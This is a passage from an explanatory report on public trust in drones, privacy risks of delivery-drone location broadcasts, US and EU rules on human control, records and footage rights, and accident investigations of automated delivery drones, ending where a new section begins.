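PytlikZillig and colleagues did not find that full autonomy reduced support for security drones more than for other drones. They had expected it to, because people might imagine security drones doing harm on their own. The Swiss specialists, by contrast, wanted a human pilot when drones monitored protests. The two results may not conflict, since an experiment needs many more people to detect that the effect of automation differs by purpose than to detect an overall effect.

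The scenarios may also have made automation easy to overlook. The description of who controlled the drone came last, after a longer passage about its purpose. The organisation was only investigating future uses, so readers had little reason to imagine a drone malfunctioning above their own street. They also rated their support for a programme, which is different from trust in a particular aircraft.

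How participants judged the end user was much more closely related to support than whether it was public or private. On a scale from "never" to "always", they rated how often the end user would:

- use the drones only to benefit the public
- be honest about anything it found or did
- be open about how, when and why it used them
- use them for values important to the participant

Four opposite statements measured distrust, and two more measured competence. Other things equal, a trustworthiness rating one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.52 points more support. The same increase in the competence rating was associated with 0.27 points more support, and in the distrust rating with 0.16 points less.

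Two of the four trustworthiness statements are about honesty and openness, so they are close to what residents ask about recordings. However, the researchers only asked what participants expected of the end user. They did not describe it as open to some participants and secretive to others, so the ratings can't show that openness itself raises support.

Distrust of companies doesn't explain the preference for government either. If it did, the penalty for a company should have shrunk once the model accounted for the trust ratings, but it grew slightly, from 0.26 to 0.30 points.

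The team repeated the survey until 2019, with more than 7,000 respondents in total and nationally representative samples in the later years. *Public Opinions of Unmanned Aerial Technologies in 2014 to 2019* (PytlikZillig, Walther and colleagues, 2019) reports that trust in the end users, the regulators and the aircraft rose over time, while overall support did not. If greater trust directly produced greater support, support should have risen too, unless something else was holding it down. In the larger samples, support was slightly higher for "drone" than for the other three names, an effect that the first experiment, with 877 people, did not detect. That experiment could have missed a small effect of automation in the same way.

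### How a choice experiment works

In a discrete choice experiment, participants choose between packages of features, so they have to give something up, whereas people who rate one scenario at a time can approve of everything. For example, one drone might be quiet and cheap but have an unlicensed operator, while another is noisier and more expensive but has a licensed operator. Researchers use a statistical model to estimate from many such choices how much a licence matters to participants, without asking them directly.

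The model gives each option a score, in which each β is the weight of one feature:

score = β₁ × (licensed) + β₂ × (noise) + β₃ × (price) + …

It then turns the scores into probabilities. With two options, A and B:

probability of choosing A = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point advantage gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance. The researchers adjust the weights until the predicted probabilities fit people's actual choices. If price is one of the features, dividing the weight of a licence by the weight of one unit of money gives the extra amount people would pay for a licensed operator.

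Kyi, Feng and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Destination Drone* to study how consumers in Japan choose between delivery services. Deliveries also affect people who aren't customers. A 2026 experiment in Poland also asked people to choose as bystanders.

### What an unlicensed operator costs

In the Polish experiment, 1,001 adults chose between two delivery drones or rejected both. They did this both as customers receiving a parcel and as bystanders. The drones differed in noise, parcel type and place of delivery, and in whether they had a licensed operator, a registration and a camera. In the customer role, participants also saw a delivery time and a price from 0 to 50 złoty.

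| Feature | Odds ratio, customers | Odds ratio, bystanders | What customers would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed operator | 1.35 | 1.54 | 17.2 złoty (about €3.80) |
| Registered drone | 1.54 | 1.60 | 24.5 złoty (about €5.40) |
| Camera, delivery to a public place | 0.91 | 1.26 | −5.9 złoty |
| Camera, delivery to a private place | 0.95 | 0.71 | −2.7 złoty (not significant) |
| One step noisier, away from homes and hospitals | 0.92 | 0.86 | −4.3 złoty |

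An odds ratio of 1.35 means that for every 100 customers who chose an unlicensed operator, 135 would choose a licensed one whose drone was otherwise identical. Among people choosing one of the two drones, about 43% of customers and about 39% of bystanders would choose the unlicensed operator. A customer would need a discount of about 17 złoty to find the unlicensed operator equally attractive.

Bystanders seem to value a licence more than customers do, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers let the weights vary from person to person. That second model also showed wide disagreement, and it implies that more than a quarter of customers gave a licence no weight or even preferred an unlicensed operator. Few people can have wanted an unlicensed operator for its own sake, so many of these customers probably just ignored whether the operator had a licence.

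Customers would pay more for registration than for a licence, which fits the demand for a register in the Department for Transport workshops. A licence might suggest that the operator is competent, carries insurance or has something to lose by breaking the rules, but the experiment can't show which of these people had in mind. Where the law requires every operator to have a licence, having one gives residents no reason to trust one company more than another. The experiment did not include the level of automation as a feature, so its results can't show whether customers value a licence more than human control.

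Bystanders preferred a drone with a camera when it delivered to a public place, perhaps because they thought the camera would help it avoid people, but preferred one without a camera when it delivered to a window, doorstep or private terrace. Participants learned only whether the drone had a camera, not whether it recorded or who kept the video.

### How a location broadcast can reveal a purchase

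Making drones easier to trace can also expose the people who use them. Berke, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Drone delivery and the value of customer privacy*, examined a risk created by Remote ID and similar broadcasts of a drone's position. An outsider could use them in three steps:

1. Record the drone's position as it collects an order from a shop.
2. Follow the signal to the address where the drone makes its delivery.
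3. Conclude that someone at that address bought something from that shop.

The outsider doesn't need access to the shop's or the drone company's records. The signal has a limited range, so tracking a long flight would probably take several receivers, but a data broker or advertiser could set them up. A flight from a supermarket reveals little about a household, but one from a pharmacy suggests that somebody there is taking medicine.

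Pooling orders can hide who bought what from someone following the drone. In an example from Berke and colleagues, one customer orders a meal and another orders medicine. If the drone completes one delivery before starting the other, the observer can match each customer to a purchase. If it visits both the restaurant and the pharmacy before going to either house, the observer has to guess. The guess has a 50% chance of being right with two orders and a 20% chance with five, provided nothing else reveals who ordered what.

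Pooling orders hides a single purchase better than repeated ones. If someone receives medicine every month and the drone combines each delivery with an order from a different shop, after a few months the pharmacy will be the only shop common to every flight to that house. An observer who saved the broadcasts could work this out. Pooling also requires a drone that can carry several orders at once.

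### What customers would pay for privacy

Berke and colleagues surveyed US consumers in August and September 2022 to find out how much they valued this protection. Their analysis covers 36,297 choices that 3,715 people made between delivery by drone and by ground vehicle. The options had different fees and waiting times, and the drone option was labeled "YES Privacy" or "NO Privacy". Participants had already read that outsiders could follow a drone from a shop to their home, and that a drone could make other stops to obscure the connection between the two.

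| Order | Value of drone privacy in money | Value in waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Take-out food | $1.84 | 13 minutes |
| Last-minute groceries | $2.09 | 19 minutes |
| Liquor store | $2.27 | 24 minutes |
| Prescription medicine | $4.43 | Not calculated |

People were willing to pay about twice as much to hide a delivery of medicine as to hide the other orders. They were least willing to pay for privacy when ordering take-out food, which would also get colder during a detour. Privacy affected the choices of women and people under 35 more than those of men and older people.

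When the fee and waiting time were the same, participants chose the ground vehicle more than four times as often as a drone without privacy protection. When the drone had privacy protection, they chose the two about equally often. This comparison covers food, groceries and liquor but not medicine.

The labels probably exaggerated the effect. The drone was marked "NO Privacy" in half of its versions, while the ground vehicle was always marked "N/A". Participants never chose between a van and a drone with no mention of privacy, which is the choice most customers would see in an app. The result shows how people may react after a warning about tracking, but not how many would think of the risk themselves.

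Berke and colleagues warn against treating the dollar amounts as exact, because the payments were hypothetical. They also cite evidence that people disclose more personal information than they say they intend to. The differences between products are more believable than the dollar amounts, since all four sets of choices used the same labels and the same kind of payment.

### Open flight data against customer privacy

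Residents want to know whose drone is overhead, but customers may not want strangers to know what they ordered, and the same person can want both at different times. Remote ID meets neither need well, because it omits the operator's name and the purpose of the flight but reveals the drone's position. The FAA's planned Session ID would not protect customers, because an observer could still watch the drone travel from the shop to the house.

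Some kinds of openness would involve little loss of privacy for customers. If the signal included the operator's name and telephone number, residents could complain without learning anything more about the parcel. Stating the purpose is riskier because, while "delivery" reveals little, "prescription delivery" could undo the protection of a pooled route.

Deciding who should see stored routes is harder. A public archive of every flight would let a neighbour check whether a drone had hovered over their garden, but it would also let anyone reconstruct years of customers' purchases. An operator could instead tell residents only which of its drones had passed over their own address, and give the complete logs to an independent auditor. This would better protect customers, but residents would have to trust the auditor. Police flights raise a similar conflict, because a route may end at the home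 of someone who called for help.

None of these experiments measured both customers' interest in hiding a drone's route and neighbours' interest in seeing it. Berke's participants chose only as customers, so their answers showed how much they valued hiding a route, but not how much neighbours would lose if they couldn't see it. In the Polish experiment, people valued registration in both roles, but nobody told them that tracing a drone might also reveal its customers.

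### Retention, access and liability

In 2018, PytlikZillig and colleagues suggested that people may be more sensitive to whether a drone records video, and to how the operator stores and shares it, than they were to its autonomy. No published drone experiment yet appears to have varied how long the operator keeps footage or who can audit it. The experiments described here also did not vary whether a named person would be liable for the flight. The closest they came was a licensed operator, but a licence does not establish who would compensate an injured bystander.

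The nearest evidence on data retention comes from research on spying. In *Understanding public acceptance of data collection by intelligence services in the Netherlands*, Oomens, van Wegberg and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,423 Dutch people six short scenarios and asked how acceptable they were. The scenarios varied the threat, the length of the operation, whose data the service collected, the method, the type of data, and whether the service kept everything or destroyed what was irrelevant. The threat, whose data it was, and retention influenced acceptance most.

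People may therefore care about data retention when they are told about it. But the Dutch result concerns an intelligence service, which works in secret and claims to prevent attacks, so it can't show how strongly people would react to a grocery delivery company that kept video of their gardens for a year.

People might not answer honestly when asked directly about access to footage. In *Body‐Worn Cameras and Policing*, researchers used a list experiment, which measures opinions that people may be reluctant to admit. In a typical version, one group receives a list of statements and another receives the same list with a sensitive statement added. Participants say only how many statements they agree with, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive one. Comparing this share with answers to a direct question shows how much people adjust their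 replies to seem acceptable. The researchers found significant adjustment in answers about whether to restrict access to footage of suspects with mental illness.

Polls can also combine several safeguards in one question. GrowSF's *72% of Voters Back Police Drones and Cameras* (2026) reported that 64% of the San Francisco voters polled supported continuous live camera monitoring of open-air drug markets, and 69% did when civil-liberties protections were added. The five-point gain is about as large as the poll's margin of error, and it doesn't show whether voters valued shorter retention, outside checks or just the word "protections".

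A choice experiment could measure how each of these safeguards affects trust separately and compare them with human control. For example, participants might choose between an operator that deletes video after a day but allows no outside checks and one that keeps it for a month and has an independent auditor. Neither is clearly better for residents, since early deletion prevents misuse but destroys evidence they might need.

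## What the law requires about control, responsibility and records

Regulators have had to decide how much human control and record-keeping to require without waiting for experiments like these. The four demands from the interviews were for a human who can intervene, an identifiable operator, data that someone can check, and a way to complain. The regulators' rules show which of these have become legal duties.

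The current US rule for small drones puts one licensed pilot in charge of each flight. A proposed US rule would move most of that responsibility to companies. European Union (EU) law requires a pilot for most flights, and EU data-protection law gives people who appear in drone footage rights that US federal law does not.

### One pilot, one drone

The FAA's Part 107 has governed most US commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds since 2016. Every flight must have a remote pilot in command, who holds an FAA certificate, is directly responsible for the flight and has the final say over it. Nearly half a million people have earned the certificate, according to *The Great Drone Debate* (Daleo, 2026).

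The pilot must be able to intervene even if software flies the whole route. According to a legal study from the National Academies, the pilot must be able to take direct command to avoid collisions and give way to other aircraft. Under FAA guidance on Part 107, the pilot can also intervene without a joystick by sending commands through the automation, such as telling the drone to land immediately, return home or fly to a new point.

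The law also requires that someone be able to see the drone and that one person fly only one drone at a time. The FAA can waive both limits, and large delivery companies also fly under air-carrier rules with their own exemptions. The legal default is therefore one person supervising one drone, but many of the flights that residents ask about are exceptions.

Part 107 requires few records, and pilots have no general duty to log their flights. They must report an accident to the FAA within ten days if it seriously injures someone or causes more than $500 of damage to other people's property, and they must give the FAA documents on request. The FAA left privacy out of Part 107 because it considered privacy beyond the rule's scope.

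### The proposed rule for flights beyond sight

The FAA published its proposed BVLOS rule, Part 108, on 7 August 2025 (FAA, 2025). The rule would replace case-by-case waivers with permits for smaller, lower-risk operations and certificates for larger or riskier ones.

The FAA missed Congress's 7 December 2026 deadline for the final rule, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. On the morning of 8 December, the rule was still with the White House office that reviews federal regulations. The details below come from the proposal, and the final rule may differ.

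The FAA calls its approach a "corporate responsibility model". According to DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), which quotes the proposal at length, the agency wants to "shift certain operating responsibilities from individuals to organizations" because software increasingly does the pilot's work. The company would have to ensure that its flights were safe and its staff qualified. It would fill two main positions:

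- **The operations supervisor** runs the whole programme and is responsible for its safety and security.
- **The flight coordinator** watches the aircraft and intervenes if necessary.

Neither would need a pilot certificate. A coordinator would need five hours' experience with the particular model of drone in the previous twelve months, and both would need security vetting by the Transportation Security Administration.

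The proposal describes the operations supervisor as "directly responsible for and the final authority" on the safe operation of all the company's drones. Part 107 uses almost the same words for the remote pilot. Final authority would therefore pass from the person handling a single flight to a manager who might oversee hundreds of flights a day without watching any of them.

### What a flight coordinator could do

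The proposal would bar designs that rely on manual flying with a stick, throttle or joystick. Coordinators could use buttons, knobs or a touchscreen, but only for simple commands such as changing speed, altitude or heading. That is less control than a police pilot has when steering a Skydio drone with a gamepad, but it could be more than UPS drone pilots have, since they can't choose a new heading.

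It is less clear whether anyone would have to monitor the flight. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists both positions as requirements for certified operators, but DroneXL concludes that the proposal would require a company to have a flight coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions called for one. On that reading, a manufacturer could design a drone to fly with nobody monitoring it if the FAA accepted the design.

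Manufacturers would also influence how many drones one person could watch. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from a drone training company, says the manufacturer's manual would have to state the ratio of aircraft to flight coordinators. The FAA would then evaluate each proposal to fly several drones individually. The published summaries give no general maximum.

The proposal caps the number of aircraft a company can fly under a permit at 100 for package delivery and 25 for aerial surveys. But a fleet of 100 could have ten coordinators or one. The number of coordinators matters more to a worried resident, and the fact sheet includes no requirement that the company publish it.

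This division of responsibility is awkward because the company would be accountable for the flight, but the manufacturer would decide much of what the company's staff could do during it. If a drone drifted towards a school and the coordinator had no command that could help, the company could blame the design, and the manufacturer could reply that the company had chosen to fly there.

### What would go on record

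The FAA proposal would require much more record-keeping than Part 107. For every flight, operators would record the date, time and duration, the aircraft's registration number, the purpose, the route and altitudes, the landing locations, and the names of the assigned staff. Operators would also keep records of mechanical problems, maintenance and training.

Some of this information would go to the FAA on a schedule, according to Pilot Institute:

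| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Total flight data | At least once a month |
| Emergency deviations and other reportable events | Within 10 days |
| Security incidents | Within 96 hours |
| Summaries of interruptions | By the 10th day of the following month |
| Registration and serial numbers of all drones | At least once every 12 months |

Under the proposal, reportable events would include unplanned landings, loss of control or communication, and any flight that caused more than $500 of property damage. A drone that lost its link and landed harmlessly in a park would have to be reported, which Part 107 does not require. The FAA could then notice a pattern of lost links before one caused an injury. Manufacturers would have to keep flight data for at least two years and give it to the FAA on request.

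These records would help answer several questions that residents asked in the British workshops, including why the drone was there and who was responsible. But the reports would go to the FAA, not to people living under the route, and the fact sheet lists no right for them to see the log of a flight over their home.

The list of flight records also leaves out video and any record of who watched it or when someone deleted it. The proposal's cybersecurity requirements would help keep intruders out of a company's data, but they wouldn't limit what the company did with footage. The FAA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) doesn't address footage either. A resident could reasonably expect from the title that it covers cameras over gardens, but it examines the personal information the agency would collect from people filing applications and reports.

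### When European law calls a flight autonomous

The main EU drone rule, Regulation 2019/947, defines an autonomous operation as one in which the drone flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". This is much narrower than the everyday meaning. In European terms, a delivery drone that plans and flies its own route is "automatic" rather than autonomous if a person can still step in. Most of the flights described so far would count as automatic.

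Guidance from the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adds an exception for lost links. If the radio connection fails and the drone flies home on its own, that part of the flight does not make the operation autonomous, even though nobody can intervene. Without this exception, a lost link could make almost any drone operation autonomous.

The regulation divides flights into three categories by risk:

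| Category | Typical flight | Autonomous operation |
|---|---|---|
| Open | A light drone that stays within sight and away from crowds | Not allowed |
| Specific | BVLOS delivery or inspection | Possible if the operator's authorisation covers it |
| Certified | Carrying passengers, or large drones over crowds | Possible after certification |

In the open category, the remote pilot must be able to keep control of the drone except when the link fails. A company operating in the specific category must usually assess the risks of its operation and get authorisation from the national aviation authority. The authority can then examine whether the drone's software is reliable enough for where it will fly.

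The operator and the remote pilot have separate duties. The operator writes the procedures, trains the staff, maintains the drones and names a remote pilot for each flight. During the flight, the pilot must follow those procedures, stay within the authorised limits and stop the flight if it endangers other aircraft, people or property. An autonomous operation may have no pilot, so the operator must assign the pilot's tasks to someone or something else for every phase of the flight.

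A related EU regulation defines a remote pilot as someone who either flies by hand or monitors an automatic flight while "remaining able to intervene and change the course at any time". It's uncertain how well a supervisor with four buttons fits this definition. Turning a drone back changes its course, but only in one direction, and landing it ends the flight. Regulation 2019/947 sets no general limit on how many drones one remote pilot may supervise in the specific category, so the national authority largely decides that too.

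Operators in the specific category must keep records of their flights, including unusual technical or operational events, for at least three years. They must also have procedures for complying with data-protection law. Unlike Part 107, the European drone rule therefore makes privacy part of running a drone service, although privacy rights themselves come from a different law.

### Rights of people on camera

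The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law, applies to video when someone in it can be identified from their face or other clues, such as an address. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, gives high-altitude footage as an example of video that may fall outside the law because nobody in it can be identified.

The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the footage. In a delivery service this is normally the company running the flights, while a cloud firm that only stores video for it is a processor. The controller must tell people who it is, why it collects their data and how long it keeps that data. This is hard when a drone passes over people who may never have visited the company's website.

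A person on camera has several rights against the controller:

- **Access.** The person can learn whether the company has footage of them and get a copy, normally without charge.
- **Erasure.** The person can ask for its deletion, though the company may refuse in some cases, for example if it needs the footage for a legal claim.
- **Restriction.** The person can ask the company to stop using the footage but not delete it, which helps if they need it as evidence.
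- **Objection.** The person can object to the filming itself, and the company must then stop unless it has strong enough reasons to continue.
- **Complaint.** The person can complain to the national data-protection authority or go to court.

EU judges have interpreted the right of access as something close to auditability. In the *Österreichische Post* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can generally learn exactly who received their data, not just the types of recipient. Later that year, in *Pankki S*, it ruled that a bank customer could find out when and why staff had looked at their data, but wasn't usually entitled to the employees' names. Neither case involved drones, but the same right of access applies to drone video.

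The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activities, which could exempt some of the hobbyists whom the British workshop participants feared most. In *Ryneš* (2014), however, the court ruled under an earlier law that a home security camera did not qualify for this exemption because it also filmed the street. A hobbyist who films only their own family would have a much stronger claim to the exemption than one who records the neighbours. Police forces come under separate data-protection rules.

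### A request for delivery footage

Suppose a delivery drone hovers beside a woman's balcony in Lyon at about 6.10 p.m. on 1 June. She recognises the company's logo and wants to know whether the drone filmed her. The company automatically deletes its video after 14 days.

1. **She identifies the controller.** The logo is enough here. Without it, she could receive the drone's remote identification signal, which in the EU includes the operator's registration number. To connect that number to a name, she would probably need help from the aviation authority or the police.
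2. **She sends a request on 5 June.** She can write an ordinary email. She gives the date, approximate time and location, and describes what she was wearing so that staff can find the right part of the video.
3. **She asks the company to preserve the footage.** The company normally has a month to reply, until 5 July, but its system would delete the video on 15 June. She therefore says that she may need it for a legal claim, and asks the company to restrict its use without deleting it.
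4. **The company searches its records.** If the camera only helped the drone avoid obstacles and saved nothing, the company can truthfully reply that it has no footage of her. If it finds a recording, it may need to blur the neighbours before sending a copy.
5. **The company replies.** Besides the copy, it should explain why it recorded the video, who received it and how long it normally keeps it. Under the reasoning in *Pankki S*, she could also learn that someone watched the video on 2 June to investigate a faulty winch.
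6. **She decides what to do next.** She can ask for deletion, use the video in a dispute or complain to France's data-protection authority.

The company can take up to two more months to answer a complicated request if it tells her about the delay within the first month. But the 14-day limit on keeping video gives her little time to find out whom to ask. If she waited until 20 June to write, the company would already have deleted the video, and it would have done nothing wrong.

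She might also receive less than she needs. If no video exists, the flight log is the best evidence of how long the drone hovered. The log probably isn't personal data about her, so the right of access may not cover it. She also can't check whether a reply of "we found nothing" is true. The data-protection authority can inspect the company's records, but only if it decides to investigate.

In the US, the outcome would depend on the state, because no federal law gives everyone a general right to obtain footage of themselves from a private company. California residents have a right to request their personal information from larger businesses, which normally have 45 days to respond. Some other states have similar laws. Residents of states without such laws may have to rely on the company's policy, or sue and try to obtain the video through the court.

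### Which demands have become duties

The table below covers commercial drones. "Required" means the law imposes a general duty, and "partly required" means the duty has large exceptions or benefits only regulators. Police flights have their own waivers and local surveillance rules.

| Public demand | US, Part 107 | US, proposed Part 108 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human who can intervene | **Required.** The remote pilot must be able to direct the drone | **Partly required.** Simple commands only, and perhaps no coordinator for some designs | **Partly required.** Required in the open category, but authorities can approve autonomous flights in the others |
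| An identifiable operator | **Partly required.** Registration and Remote ID, but only authorities can get the name | **Partly required.** The same, with more information for the FAA | **Partly required.** The signal gives a registration number, and a company that films people must identify itself |
| Data that someone can check | **Absent.** No general duty to log flights | **Partly required.** The FAA can check flight records, but residents cannot | **Partly required.** Authorities can check records, and people on camera can request a copy |
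| A way to complain | **Absent.** No duty on operators to handle complaints | **Absent** from the FAA's summary of the proposal | **Partly required.** Data-protection authorities must handle complaints about personal data, but drone operators need no general complaints line |

The US rules are strongest on human control, the demand that the public stressed least. Part 107 requires a human who can intervene but does not require anyone to handle complaints. One reason is that Part 107 is a safety rule from an aviation regulator, whose main concern is that somebody can stop a collision.

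The law everywhere only partly covers identification, even though it was the top concern in the workshops. Authorities can already identify a registered owner, but the public can't. US owners must register and mark a drone before flying it, under a rule reproduced in MTSU's *Task B. Operating Rules*, part of a university textbook, but neither step tells a person on the ground the owner's name.

The proposed US rule would weaken the requirement for human intervention and strengthen the requirement to keep records. This could be a sensible exchange for a regulator, since good records of thousands of flights may reveal more than thousands of individual pilots would notice. But residents would lose some human control and couldn't see the records kept in its place.

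### Should the pilot or the company be responsible?

Supporters of Part 108 argue that the company makes most of the important decisions. It chooses the aircraft, the routes, the software and the number of people on duty. A coordinator who monitors flights on a map has little influence over these choices, so holding that person responsible for a crash might satisfy the public without making the next flight safer. The company could correct a software fault across its whole fleet, whereas retraining one pilot would help only that pilot's flights.

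AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the main US trade association for uncrewed vehicles, describes the current rules as a patchwork of waivers and exemptions that has made it hard for operators to expand. A service with thousands of daily flights could not afford a licensed pilot for each drone. The need to expand is a good argument for a general rule, but it is not evidence that automation is safer. A pilot's mistake usually affects one drone, while a fault in shared software can affect the whole fleet on the same day.

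Critics object to losing a qualified individual with the authority to stop a flight. Michelle Duquette, a former licensed aircraft dispatcher, argues in *Clear Words, Safer Skies* that anyone who makes operational decisions should be more accountable. US airline dispatchers share responsibility for a flight with its captain, and either can refuse to let it depart. Both hold licences that the FAA can suspend. A flight coordinator without a licence might find it harder to ground the fleet in windy weather if the company had promised 500 deliveries.

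Under the proposal, the FAA could still enforce the rules by acting against the company's permit or certificate. This is a heavier penalty than suspending one pilot, but the agency might use it less readily because doing so could shut down an entire service. Daleo reports that critics also doubt whether the FAA could enforce the rules across so many BVLOS flights.

Another weakness of the corporate model is that some companies would take over the pilot's responsibility without having to show the FAA a safety management system. This is a company's formal process for finding and correcting risks, and it is the most obvious replacement for an individual pilot's judgement. According to the FAA's privacy assessment, only applicants for a certificate would have to submit one. A delivery company with up to 100 drones could operate under a permit instead.

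Pilots' groups have focused on a more immediate danger, collisions at low altitude. The proposal would give drones right of way over some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most crowded areas. The National Agricultural Aviation Association, whose members spray crops from low-flying aircraft, objected in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many provisions "severely endanger" such aircraft. VAI's *Part 108* sets out the helicopter industry's position that drones should always give way because they are more manoeuvrable.

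A coalition that includes the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) points out that medical, firefighting and power-line helicopters regularly fly below 400 feet. It wants every BVLOS drone to carry equipment that can detect aircraft whether or not they broadcast a signal. The coalition is asking for better automation more than for a human pilot. Someone watching a map 500 miles away can't see a helicopter that sends no signal, so returning responsibility to that person would not prevent a collision.

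Ryan reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft will avoid collisions. This finding supports the pilots' worry about the airspace, but it doesn't settle who should be responsible for a flight.

Industry groups and many drone operators objected to the proposal's bar on manual control, according to a summary of the public comments by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). They may want pilots to be able to fly manually when inspecting a damaged bridge, for example, or when something happens that the software's designers did not expect. But the bar does have some logic for a large fleet. Given the problems with sudden takeovers that Butler and colleagues described, a simple "hold" or "land" command might be safer than a hurried attempt to steer.

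Critics of the proposal want someone who can intervene, and its supporters partly agree, accepting that a coordinator may need to. The two sides disagree more about whether that person should answer to the regulator or only to an employer.

European law combines the two kinds of responsibility. An operator must have safe procedures and trained staff and, for any flight that is not autonomous, must also name a remote pilot with duties of their own. The FAA could similarly hold companies responsible while licensing flight coordinators and protecting their right to stop a flight. This would cost more than the proposed system and would be worth the money only if human supervisors prevent accidents.

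## What accident records show about human intervention

Accident records help test whether a remote supervisor can prevent a crash. The best-documented failures of highly automated civil drones happened in Zurich in 2019, at an Amazon test range in Oregon in 2024 and at a crane in Arizona in 2025. A 2026 crash in Michigan is still under investigation. In Zurich and Oregon, the supervisor had either only seconds to act or no sign of trouble. The best chance to intervene came in Arizona, where one drone hit the crane more than seven minutes before a second took off towards it.

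### The Zurich crash of May 2019

Swiss Post hired the manufacturer Matternet to fly blood samples across Zurich. On 9 May 2019, a Matternet M2 returning to a hospital without cargo fell into a wood about 50 metres from two kindergarten teachers and a group of children. Nobody was hurt.

The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board, a public body independent of both companies, recovered the drone's memory card. The times below come from the board's *Final Report No. 2390*, which it approved in 2023. Matternet's remote supervisor, whom it called a flight director, watched the drone's GPS data, the weather and nearby air traffic, and could order the drone to land, hold, resume or return.

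| Time | What happened | What the flight director could do |
|---|---|---|
| 10:37:35 | The drone took off | Use any of the four commands |
| 10:38:22 | All three motion sensors began to record strong vibration | Use any command, but the screen did not show the vibration |
| 10:38:24 | The third sensor's readings moved away from those of the other two | The same |
| 10:38:46 | The disagreement passed a set limit, and the software stopped the motors and released the parachute | Nothing |
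| 10:38:48 | The log recorded the impact | Nothing |

The last interval looks too short for the STSB's estimate that the drone fell from about 100 metres, which would take about 4.5 seconds in free fall. The height or one of the times must be wrong. Either way, the flight director could not have helped, because the motors had stopped.

The drone carried three motion sensors, but its software could use only two at a time. Software can detect a disagreement between two sensors but needs a third to identify the wrong reading and discard it. A week before the crash, the flight controller's manufacturer had recommended a setting that used all three. It published the advice in an online forum, and the bulletin did not yet cover controllers of the same age as Matternet's.

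The flight director had time to press a button in the 24 seconds between the first strong vibration and the release of the parachute, but had no reason to. Even a warning might not have saved the drone, because "land" and "hold" both depended on the flight controller, which was already failing to keep it level. The STSB suspected that a bird strike or a damaged propeller caused the vibration, but never established the cause.

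The parachute should have prevented a hard impact, but its rope broke on a sharp edge of the drone's frame. The teachers and children didn't hear the warning signal. None of the four commands let the flight director release the parachute earlier, although an international standard published the year before called for a manual trigger as well as an automatic one.

### An earlier landing in the lake

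Another Matternet drone carrying laboratory samples had come down in Lake Zurich on 25 January 2019. A short circuit had probably cut power to its GPS. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 223904* (2019), the drone could no longer determine its position, so its software switched off the motors and released the parachute, as designed.

Swiss Post said the safety mechanisms had "worked flawlessly", in an account carried by the postal association IPC (2019). The parachute did open, and nobody was hurt. But the STSB later pointed out that the drone was still flying stably when its motors stopped. It could in principle have landed under power, either automatically or with someone steering it by sight.

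In the January crash, the software ended the flight within seconds, so the flight director had no chance to intervene. The STSB concluded that neither flight director in 2019 could have intervened in time, and it recommended that drones attempt a controlled end to the flight before deploying the parachute.

### Motors that stopped in the air

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone takes off, flies and lands by itself. On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing new software on two MK30s in Pendleton, Oregon, when their propellers stopped more than 200 feet above the ground. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*, the drones' systems had wrongly registered a landing and shut the propellers down.

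The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, found that a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update probably caused one crash, according to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Bloomberg reported that rain had disturbed the lidar, a laser sensor that measures height, but Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB found there was no rain in the area that day.

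An object dropped from 200 feet hits the ground in about 3.5 seconds, ignoring air resistance. A supervisor would have had that long to notice the failure, understand it and restart the motors. The supervisor might not have received an alert at all, because software that registers a normal landing doesn't report a fault.

Another sensor would probably have helped more than a faster supervisor. The previous model, the MK27, had switches underneath that closed when it touched the ground. According to a Bloomberg source cited in Futurism's *Droning On*, the MK27's software was designed to confirm a landing only when two of three sensors agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30, which drops packages from the air instead of landing in the customer's yard.

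### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two MK30 drones on delivery flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes NTSB records, has the factual findings for both aircraft.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 | The crane arrives at a building site |
| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the rooftops and finds no obstruction |
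| 7:30–8:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 9:47:10 | The first drone takes off |
| 9:49:03 | Its data stop about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 9:56:25 | The second drone departs |
| 9:58:08 | Amazon loses contact with the second drone |

The drones were meant to fly at about 200 feet, and the crane reached about 197 feet. Amazon's crews checked for obstacles once in the morning and again around midday. The crane had stood near the route for about two hours, and the next check was about two hours away.

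A supervisor watching a map could have prevented the first collision only if the map showed the crane. The second collision is harder to excuse because the second drone departed more than seven minutes after the first drone's data ended, which left ample time to keep it on the ground. The supervisor could also have turned it back or landed it during its short flight, if Amazon's system allowed those commands.

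The NTSB's factual findings don't cover what the supervisor saw, whether an alert sounded or whether one person was watching both drones. A crash can look like a lost link from a control room, so someone may have waited for the first drone to reconnect. Waiting would be understandable with one aircraft, but it would be a poor reason to send another along the same route.

The crane operator felt the first impact, stopped work and was still assessing the damage when the second drone hit. If the operator had been able to phone Amazon's control room straight away, the call might have prevented the second crash. The British workshop participants wanted a phone number for complaints, but such a number could also help prevent accidents.

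### A wire above a garden

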